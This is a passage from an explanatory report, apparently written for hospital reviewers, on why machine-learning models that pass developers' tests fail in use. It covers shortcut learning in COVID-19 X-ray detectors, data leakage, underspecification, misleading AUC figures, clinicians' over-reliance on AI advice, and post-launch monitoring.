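They tried this on two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of the ten patterns the method found in the data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, was strongly linked to contradictions in the data, but the test did not show that either classifier relied on it.

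The patterns can also help repair a model. When BERT was used to detect toxic online comments, its accuracy was 59% in the group where it did worst. Retraining its final layer with groups based on nine of the discovered patterns raised worst-group accuracy to 72%, close to the 70% that earlier researchers had reached with hand-labelled groups. The method found six of the eight identity groups in the hand-made labels but missed "male" and "female".

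The method can find only patterns that fit a simple true-or-false rule, which excludes many differences of topic or style. Its edits can also change more than the pattern. When the researchers checked 100 accepted edits, the correct category had stayed the same in 94. The method also needs examples with known answers and access to the classifier's probabilities, so a buyer may not be able to use it on a closed product that gives open-ended answers.

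### Does larger and more varied training help?

There is a good argument that broader training should reduce these failures. If a model is trained on more kinds of text, fewer of the cases it handles will be unlike its training data, and that data will include more examples in which a misleading pattern fails. Ravuru and Srivastava's results partly support this. RoBERTa, which had the stronger general training, relied on fewer of these patterns than BERT. On a test set designed so that a shortcut based on shared words would fail, RoBERTa was 74% accurate and BERT about 52%.

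But RoBERTa did slightly worse than BERT on the worst group of online comments (56% against 59%) before any repair. Extra text contains more sentences that share words without agreeing, which may weaken one pattern, but it may also contain more abuse aimed at the same groups of people, which would repeat another.

Larger models also gave mixed results. In Shaib and colleagues' experiment, the largest OLMo 2 model handled rewording much better than the smallest when the structure still came from the right subject (84% against 53%), but its performance dropped at least as much when the structure came from another subject. Wang and colleagues found that larger models were no more resistant to the surname link. However, their largest model in that comparison had only a billion weights, so their claim that the problem is "immune to model scaling" goes well beyond the controlled evidence. None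 of these studies tested the strongest models available in autumn 2026, so they don't show how much recent training has helped.

New features such as memory can bring the problem back in another form. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examined AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, with a memory of earlier work. In one example, an agent doing simulated household chores has often used the microwave to heat things. It may then go to the microwave whenever a retrieved memory mentions one, even if the current task doesn't require it.

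In one pairing of a model with a memory system, memory raised accuracy on ordinary household tasks from 52% to 76%. It also raised the share of spurious reasoning from 7% to 62% on cases built to contain a misleading pattern with an unrecorded cause. The researchers designed those cases to cause trouble, so the 62% isn't a rate for normal use. But an agent's actions become new memories, so the same agent could develop different habits at two organisations that buy it, even if the developer never updates the model.

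Better training also can't prevent a request from going to the wrong server or a vendor from changing a default, but it may help people find such faults afterwards. When Anthropic gave its Opus 4.7 model the code changes behind the Claude Code faults, along with the surrounding code, the model found the deletion bug, which the older Opus 4.6 had missed.

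## Why do a developer's test results often miss these failures?

The accuracy figures in a vendor's brochure usually come from testing the model on cases that the developer picked at random from its own records and held back from training. This kind of test can reveal overfitting, but it almost never reveals that a model relies on shortcuts, because the patterns behind those shortcuts also appear in the held-back cases.

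### Held-back cases share the training data's habits

In the invented X-ray data, a scanner's mark appeared on 90% of the pneumonia images and 10% of the healthy ones. If the developer sets aside 200 of the 1,000 images at random for testing, the mark will appear in the test set at about the same rates. Training on the other 800 images teaches the model to use the mark, and doing so gives it a score of about 90% on the test. A bigger test set from the same records would only make this misleading score more precise. The same problem arises when a model relies on patterns in how staff position patients, choose whom to X-ray or write down diagnoses.

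Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. Images of the new disease were scarce, so many groups took their COVID-19 images from one collection and the rest from another. Any consistent difference between the two collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what the networks learned. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health. Their second, from the Valencia region of Spain, combined 1,596 COVID-19 images from the regional hospital system with 96,270 other images from a single hospital.

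Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-back images from it (AUC 0.98), but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images (AUC 0.74). The researchers presumably measure that loss from an AUC of 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from their own dataset and badly on the other. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts because it came from one region, but its COVID-19 images came from more hospitals than its other images, and from a different period.

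DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gap. Simpler models showed the same gap, so the networks' complexity didn't cause it. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish image as COVID-19 only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it, so it is unlikely to have come from the two datasets defining a case differently.

The researchers then swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. In the X-ray without COVID-19, the new marker raised the network's predicted odds of the disease about a million-fold. When they swapped random patches of the same size instead, only about 4 in 1,000 had a larger effect. The test used a single pair of images, so it shows that the network used the markers but not how often they determined the diagnosis.

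The models probably did little direct harm. According to the team's computer science school at the University of Washington (Allen School, 2021), they were rarely or never used clinically, though at least one had reached several hospitals, perhaps only for research.

Later studies found subtler shortcuts and confirmed that the early scores were too high. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts, so covering the markers isn't enough. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) retested published models on data from several hospitals and contradicted many of the original reports of AUCs above 0.90. Collecting more images doesn't necessarily help either, according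 to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025).

But some COVID-19 detectors performed fairly well on outside data. In late 2021, AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported on a network trained on 19,784 images from the Henry Ford Health System in Michigan. Its AUC was 0.84 to 0.87 at the system's own four sites and 0.77 to 0.83 on seven outside datasets. Its training images with and without COVID-19 came from the same health system, which may be why its AUC fell less than other detectors' did.

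### Leakage from the test set or the future

A test on held-back cases is fair only if the developer kept those cases out of training. Leakage occurs when information from the test set, or from after the time of prediction, gets into training. The model then gets a high score by using information that it won't have in use.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe several ways this happens. In one study that predicted gene mutations from tissue samples, the same patients appeared in both the training and test data, although the study's claim was about new patients. A model can do well in such a test by recognising the patient. Some developers also copy rare cases to balance their data. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of the same case can end up in both the training and test data.

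Information from the future can enter through the inputs. One model for predicting high blood pressure had the patient's blood-pressure drugs among its inputs. A doctor who knows that a patient takes these drugs doesn't need the prediction, and a newly ill patient isn't taking them yet. (The antibiotics in Epic's first sepsis model caused a similar problem.)

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, including 156 of the 171 papers examined in a review of legal research. These totals don't show how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. The list also defines leakage broadly, including studies with no test set and studies whose test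 cases didn't represent the population of interest. It covers research papers, not commercial products.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars, all with shared data and code, to see how much leakage can change a conclusion. Four of the papers claimed that complex machine-learning models were far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four and found no errors in the other eight. One of the four had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so the estimates could carry information from one to the other. After correction, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three of the papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth.

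All four papers had passed peer review at leading political science journals, and according to Princeton University, nobody could have caught the errors by reading them. A hospital committee can't expect to do better by reading a vendor's white paper, but it can ask how the developer split the data, or run the model on patients who arrive after training. If the model has to give its score before anyone knows the outcome, it can't use information from the future.

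### An average can rise while one group does worse

Suppose a vendor offers an updated model and tests both versions on 1,000 people who have the disease, including 100 from a smaller group.

| | Old version catches | New version catches |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group (900 ill people) | 792 (88%) | 846 (94%) |
| Smaller group (100 ill people) | 70 (70%) | 40 (40%) |
| Everyone | 862 (86%) | 886 (89%) |

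In the smaller group, the new version misses 60 ill people, up from 30. Overall sensitivity still rose, so the vendor can truthfully call the new version better, and a committee that saw only the bottom row would approve the update.

The groups that matter needn't be demographic. In *Your ML model passed every test*, a guest article for VentureBeat, Pandey (2026) advises companies to break results down by time period, input source and customer type as well. Pandey says failures in use almost always occur in one such segment, but this is a practitioner's experience and the article gives no data.

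Breaking results down by group doesn't help if a group is missing from the test. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study on diagnosing autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest, so its test couldn't show how the model handled them.

### Models with equal scores can behave differently

In the invented X-ray data, using the mark raises the test score, so almost any training run would produce a model that uses it. In other data, several rules fit equally well, and which one the model learns depends on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally on held-back cases but behave differently on other cases.

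The paper's simplest example is a standard epidemic model. Each infected person infects β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, cases grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 1.2 and D = 1, so the first few weeks of case counts can't distinguish the two epidemics. But each early case leads to three new infections in the first epidemic and 1.2 in the second. At the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first, compared with about 1.5% in the second. If the first pair of values were correct, a forecaster whose software happened to settle on the second would fit the early data perfectly but underestimate the peak by a factor of 20.

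D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained 50 networks to recognise objects in photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. They tested all 50 on ordinary photographs held back from training and on heavily distorted versions of them taken from a public test collection. Tests that deliberately change the conditions in this way are called stress tests.

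| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Spread between networks (standard deviation, percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

A spread of 2.4 points probably means that the best and worst of the 50 networks differed by about ten points on pixelated photographs. On ordinary photographs, the gap would be about half a point. The small differences in scores on ordinary photographs were also a poor guide to which networks would handle distorted ones best. A larger network trained on far more data was more accurate throughout, but its copies still varied much more on some distorted photographs than on ordinary ones.

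The researchers found similar effects in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions, again changing only the random start of the final training stage. The versions' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Two versions were calibrated almost identically on the four familiar camera types but clearly differently on the fifth, where the same risk score would have indicated a different probability of disease depending on the version.

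D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten versions of a model that identifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy by skin type. For one of the darker types, with 798 test cases, accuracy differed between versions by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). Chance could explain the differences for the other types they examined. They call these results exploratory, and the results are weak evidence that randomness in training affects some groups more than others.

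The language results are clearer. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an older language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. On the ordinary test, each version's scores had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human judgements. But when the sentences mentioned occupations, some versions relied much more on gender stereotypes than others. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

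These findings are compatible with TableShift, which found that models that did better on familiar cases generally did better on unfamiliar ones too. TableShift compared different methods, whose scores could be far apart. D'Amour and colleagues compared near-identical models, whose ordinary scores were little help in predicting which would do better on unfamiliar cases. A buyer can still use the ordinary score to reject a clearly worse product.

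Underspecification also limits how long a test result stays useful. If a vendor retrains its model and gets the same held-back score, the new version may still behave differently on an unfamiliar scanner, so somebody has to repeat the stress tests on the version the hospital will use. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave's team audited hundreds of model versions in their COVID-19 work, because one set of training instructions can produce a range of models.

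### The same AUC can hide very different results

The AUC measures ranking across all thresholds, including many that no hospital would use. Suppose a screening clinic can accept false alarms for at most 10% of its healthy patients and is choosing between two models.

Two models with the same AUC can catch very different shares of ill patients at a given threshold. Suppose Model A scores 60% of the ill patients higher than every healthy patient, and the other 40% higher than only half of the healthy patients. Its AUC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Model B scores every ill patient higher than 80% of the healthy patients and lower than the other 20%, so its AUC is also 0.80. At a threshold that flags 10% of the healthy patients, Model A catches 60% of the ill patients. Model B catches none, because 20% of the healthy patients score higher than any ill patient.

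Even when the AUC falls at a new site, it doesn't show how many false alarms or missed cases staff will see. In *A deep learning algorithm using CT images to screen for Corona virus* (2021), a model that screened CT scans for COVID-19 had an AUC of 0.93 in internal validation and 0.81 in external validation. At the chosen threshold, sensitivity fell from 88% to 83%, but specificity fell from 87% to 67%, so the share of uninfected patients with a false alarm rose from 13% to 33%. A clinic would need to know that false-alarm rate to plan its follow-up tests.

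An AUC reported without a confidence interval can also make the result of a small test look more certain than it is. One of the civil-war papers without leakage reported an AUC of 0.85, but its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95.

### Ranking the evidence

The table lists the weakest kind of evidence first. Each entry assumes that the developer has prevented leakage and that the test is large enough.

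| Kind of test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-back set | The model only memorised its training cases | Shortcuts, other sites, later changes |
| Later time period, same source | Performance had already collapsed by the test date | Shortcuts that still work there, other sites |
| External validation | The model works only with the developer's own patients, equipment and habits | Shortcuts common to both places, the buyer's own site |
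| Local validation | The model fits the buyer's present cases badly | Small groups, later drift, how staff will respond |
| Trial in use | The model fails to help at the trial sites when staff act on it | Other sites, rare harms, later changes |

A model can do much worse when it is tested on data from a later period than the data it was trained on. STAT and MIT built an imitation of Epic's sepsis model that looked useful when patients from all years were mixed, but was barely better than chance when it was trained on the early years and tested on the last ones. External validation is an even stronger test, but the cataract system passed it at three hospitals and then did much worse in a trial at five clinics.

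Real use can be harder than tests on stored images. AuntMinnie's *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial* reports that a chest X-ray system reached an AUC of 0.70 in real time. The system was right in 63.5% of cases, while two experienced radiologists were right in 67.8% and 68.6%. The radiologists' low scores show that the task itself was hard, so the system fell short by less than its 63.5% suggests.

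A buyer may need to rank this evidence differently. A good trial at distant hospitals shows that a model can help somewhere, while three months of silent testing at the buyer's own hospital may show more about whether it suits the scanners and patients there. But if a small hospital sees only 20 people with the disease in those months and the model catches 16, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. A large external validation may therefore be the better guide for a rare disease.

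Developers point out, correctly, that no test can cover every site, and a buyer who insisted on proof for every hospital, scanner and patient group would never buy a model. But a developer can still test the differences that matter most. It can hold back all the images from one type of camera for testing, as D'Amour and colleagues did, or report results for each hospital instead of one average. If accuracy ranges from 70% to 95% across six hospitals, a buyer learns that it depends heavily on the site, even if the buyer's own hospital isn't one of the six. Hospitals also have good reason to validate a model locally, since neither they nor the developer can know how well it will work there until someone tests it.

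### What a passed external test does not guarantee

External validation exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new site. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both, a model can gain accuracy at both by recognising men. The researchers had already attributed half of their networks' performance to shortcuts that failed on the outside data. Since some of the remaining performance probably came from shortcuts too, they concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the total.

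"AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal" also recommends examining which parts of the image a model uses, and treats this as a precondition for clinical use. Maps of those parts helped reveal the models' reliance on markers in the X-rays. But the maps also highlighted the lungs in some images, so a map that looks right for one patient is weak evidence that the model is sound. Janizek, quoted by the Allen School, warns that such a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only after looking at many.

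An external result also covers only one version of a model at one threshold. If the vendor retrains the model or the hospital chooses a different threshold, the published sensitivity and specificity may no longer apply.

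## Can people without machine-learning training spot the failures themselves?

In experiments on clinicians and lay people, explanations of a model's output have seldom exposed a defect that nobody had pointed out. People did better when somebody put the model's errors next to its correct answers. Explanations are a common proposal for catching what test scores miss, on the theory that clinicians who can see the reason for a pneumonia rating should notice when it is a bad one. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, FDA guidance calls on developers to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review. Maps of what a network used did help DeGrave's team find the markers in COVID-19 X-rays, but those researchers knew the technology and were looking for shortcuts.

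### Clinicians working with a biased model

Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues published a randomised study in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read short accounts of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

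The researchers gave each clinician two cases without a model, then six with a model's ratings. Three of those ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the X-rays. For a patient over 80, the map might highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age and does not help diagnose pneumonia.

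Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Model | Heat map | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | No | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Sound | Yes | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (2.2 using the table's rounded figures), but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the recovery may be due to chance. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points worse off than with no model.

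The test was hard because nobody can work out a rule about age from three ratings, and clinicians couldn't compare the model's ratings across many patients. But they could have noticed when a map highlighted bone instead of lung, and few seem to have drawn the right conclusion. Jabbour's reason for this is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to show. A committee that approves a doubtful model because "the doctor makes the final decision" is relying on a safeguard that worked badly in this test.

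### Looking for a shortcut that nobody has named

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) gave people a task closer to a reviewer's. They asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a model for identifying dog breeds in photographs, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some versions of the model were sound, and others relied on a misleading signal that the researchers had planted in the training pictures, such as a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. About half the participants had trained a model before, 52 had no familiarity with machine learning and 47 had only a little.

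Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The researchers had also tested these explanations on hand X-rays, where the planted signal was a hospital's tag.

| Explanation | What it displays | What a user must do to discover reliance on a tag |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The parts of one image that most affected the output | Look at an image with a tag and notice the colour on it |
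| Concept score | How strongly one output responds to a feature that the user has chosen | Think of tags, collect images that have them and run the test |
| Training-example ranking | The training cases that most influenced the output for one image | Choose an image with a tag and notice that the top-ranked cases have tags too |

The experiment didn't include counterfactual explanations, which show an altered version of the case that would have received a different output. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), comparing the two versions can reveal which features the model relies on. The user still has to recognise that one of those features shouldn't matter.

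Adebayo and colleagues warned one randomly chosen group about possible misleading signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | No warning: sound model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: sound model | Warning: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept score | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

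The faulty model's median rating fell below the middle of the scale only among people who had both a warning and concept scores. Adebayo and colleagues therefore concluded that none of the methods worked when the signal was unknown, and that only concept scores helped when people knew about a visible signal in advance. The heat maps may have helped slightly more than this conclusion suggests, because people who saw them rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one even without a warning. But a rating of 3 means "undecided", and an undecided committee may well buy a model with excellent test scores.

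The hand X-ray experiment shows why heat maps are hard to interpret. The researchers added the hospital's tag to every training image of one age group so that a model would learn to use it. They then compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, scoring the match from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The four heat-map methods averaged between 0.65 and 0.81 for models that relied on the tag, but still averaged between 0.46 and 0.61 for models that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, and removing the tag and running the model again would be a better test. When the researchers used a blurred background instead of a tag, the methods scored at most 0.21, even for models that depended on the blur.

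Later research gives heat maps only limited support. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heat maps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations that used examples or concepts did better in several studies. The reviewers call the research as a whole methodologically fragile, and most of it doesn't test whether clinicians can find a shortcut.

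### Explanations that make a bad model look good

An accurate explanation can raise trust in a model that deserves none. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts who will pass the US bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers. It predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass, using no other information. Because nearly all candidates pass, the model is right 93.7% of the time. Predicting that everyone passes would be right 94.8% of the time, but the study's participants didn't know that.

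The researchers showed 83 lay people eight candidates and the model's prediction for each. The first group saw little more than the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had built the model. The second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third group saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others and profiles of similar candidates. Everything on the screen was correct, but none of it showed which facts the model used.

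People who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than those who saw the least, among whom 12 of 28 mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either other group. Only three of the 83 participants partly understood what the model was doing, and nobody worked out the whole rule.

That last result isn't surprising, because eight candidates are very few to infer a rule from. The extra information had a significant effect on only one of the fairness ratings, the one about race. The rise in agreement and trust matters more to a reviewer, because a vendor with no intention to mislead can easily put the same kinds of chart in a dashboard.

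Explanations can also confuse people. In experiments described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants tried to learn how an image classifier made decisions so they could predict them. They predicted less accurately when given uninformative explanations than when given none.

Language models can explain their advice in prose, which might seem easier to check than a coloured X-ray. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, some with advice from GPT-4, which is now an old model. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without it. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's mistakes.

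Their figures for wrong advice don't support that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with the standard output, which had little or no explanation. When shown a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, radiologists chose its wrong first entry 80% of the time.

The step-by-step version was also right more often than the standard output (80% of cases against 75%), which may account for some of its benefit. In cases where all versions were right or all were wrong, the researchers found no significant benefit from the reasoning, though another analysis that adjusted for the model's errors still favoured it. The reasoning may well have made radiologists more willing to accept good advice, which is useful but wouldn't protect them from a model with a hidden defect.

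### Following wrong advice

Experience reduces over-reliance on a model's advice but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The researchers made up the suggestions and included many errors, so these percentages don't predict what happens in a working clinic.

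People may accept advice that they don't fully trust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. Asking staff whether they trust a model is therefore a poor way to find out whether they follow its advice.

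A person who gives the same wrong answer as a model can have made the mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* checked for this by generating suggestions that some physicians never saw. Physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for those who didn't see it. The difference could be due to chance, but without the comparison group, all 29 matches would have looked like over-reliance.

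Some experts make the opposite mistake and reject correct AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. The nurse study also mentions research on 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice, right or wrong. A warning that only makes staff suspicious of all AI advice could therefore do harm.

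A more specific warning helped in an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In it, 175 students classified pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy according to which colour of cell was more common, a task that people can do well alone. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong advice on the other ten, which all had the same 40/60 mix of dark and light cells.

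| What the students knew about the AI | Errors on the samples with wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |

The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. The warning didn't make students worse on samples where the advice was correct. The uninformed students later estimated that 22% of the advice had been wrong, close to the true figure of 17%, so they had noticed that the AI made mistakes but still followed some of the wrong advice. In a later experiment that used a general warning, participants with the AI still made more errors than people who worked without one.

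People may miss a model's failure even when they see the outcome of every case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians learned each outcome immediately, yet they gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

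The labels looked accurate because physicians followed them. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low" ones, only because fewer "low" patients got the drug. To find the mistake, a physician had to remember 60 cases and compare only the treated patients in each group. A table of recoveries by label and treatment would have shown the mistake.

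In a second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The 118 physicians still rated its effectiveness at about 68 for "high" patients and 47 for "low" ones. Vinas and colleagues accept that relying on the AI may be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing about the disease and has not been told whether the system is experimental. That may excuse the treatment decisions, but it is a weaker excuse for rating an ineffective drug so highly after seeing 60 outcomes.

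### Errors laid side by side

The best contrary evidence comes from *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), in which 26 non-experts used software that collects a model's errors for them. It shows pictures from one category at a time, with correctly classified ones on the left and misclassified ones on the right. The user then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have…". The software sorts the pictures by how well they match the description and scores how well the description separates errors from correct answers, so the user can try another description.

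Participants examined two models. One classified birds as land birds or waterbirds, partly by using the background, and the other looked for blond hair in celebrity portraits, where hair colour was linked to gender. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each set of pictures. Many named forests or water as the bird model's problem, and many wrote "men" for the portrait model. Some also noticed that the portrait model often failed on "dirty blonde" or bleached hair, a weakness that the researchers say nobody had identified before.

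Some suggestions were poor, as people also blamed wings, teeth, and "hats or bows". Lee and colleagues retrained the models using each person's best description, which they chose by checking afterwards which one worked best, so the results look somewhat better than they should. For the birds, average accuracy in the worst group rose from 63% with ordinary training to 70%, but overall accuracy fell from 96% to 84%. The researchers also found 31 weaknesses in a model trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, but without the non-experts' help.

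The invented X-ray data shows why sorting the errors helps so much. All 450 pneumonia images that the mark-only model gets right have the scanner's mark, and none of the 50 it gets wrong do. Anyone who compared the two groups could see the difference, although it might take a radiographer to explain it. Someone looking at a single image with a heat map would have to guess that the mark mattered.

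But sorting the errors works only if the test cases include some where the shortcut fails. If every pneumonia image had the mark and no healthy image did, the model would make no errors and there would be nothing to sort. The early COVID-19 datasets were close to this. Reviewers would then need errors the model made on images from another hospital. Someone also has to know the correct answers, and the reviewers have to understand the images, which most adults can do for a forest or blond hair but few can do for an X-ray.

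Showing people the training data seems to help much less than showing them errors. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments in which 769 people looked at pictures that had supposedly taught an AI to recognise emotions. In one version, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. Most participants noticed no bias. They became suspicious when the system misread Black people's expressions but did well with white people's. Black participants were more likely to notice a problem in the training pictures, especially when the unhappy faces were Black. The research paper, *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), calls the failure to notice the bias a significant cognitive limitation that anyone explaining algorithmic bias should take into account.

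The experiments differed in how much participants had to work out for themselves. Clinicians with a heat map had to suspect a defect, identify it and test the idea, all from a few cases. Lee and colleagues' participants were shown the errors and only had to say what the pictures had in common. Together, the studies suggest that people seldom infer a hidden defect from an explanation, but can often describe a pattern in a sorted set of errors or judge a suspicion that somebody has already named. The evidence about judging suspicions is more limited than the evidence about describing patterns, since it comes mainly from one explanation method in one study of dog photographs.

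### How closely the participants resemble reviewers

None of these experiments tested a hospital committee or a procurement team. Adebayo and colleagues' task was the closest, because participants had to decide whether to recommend a model, and about half had little or no knowledge of machine learning. But the model classified dog breeds, and no patients or budget were at stake. The clinicians in the JAMA study had similar training to a committee's medical members, but they were diagnosing patients, not deciding whether a hospital should use the model. The lay people who judged the bar-exam model and the bird photographs knew about as much machine learning as many reviewers do, but they lacked a reviewer's knowledge of the workplace.

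Real reviewers also have colleagues to consult, a vendor to question and usually more than a few minutes. This should help, but a longer process also gives the vendor more time to present reassuring charts. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

Reviewing a whole system can be easier than judging a single case. A doctor with one 84-year-old patient has little reason to question a high pneumonia rating, because the patient may well have pneumonia. But a reviewer can ask for the ratings of 500 past patients, grouped by age. If the model gave a high rating to 90 of the 100 patients over 80, and only 30 of those 100 had pneumonia, the reviewer can see without a heat map that the model gives too many patients over 80 a high rating.

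## What can monitoring after launch detect, and what does it miss?

Once a model is in use, an organisation can monitor its inputs, its outputs and how often those outputs turn out to be right. Software can compare this month's inputs and outputs with earlier ones overnight, without needing the correct answers. A reviewer learns far more from checking whether the outputs are right, but this takes longer, and somebody has to supply the correct answers.

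### Inputs, outputs and results

| What the organisation watches | What it needs | When a problem can appear | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A summary of the training data, or of cases from a period when the model worked well | Once enough new cases have arrived, often within days or weeks | A change in the link between input and answer |
| Outputs | A record of the model's scores from such a period | Also within days or weeks | A change in that link, and new errors that leave the overall pattern of scores the same |
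| Results | Correct answers for at least a sample of cases | Once the answers arrive, sometimes after years | Harm to small groups, and mistakes that nobody follows up |

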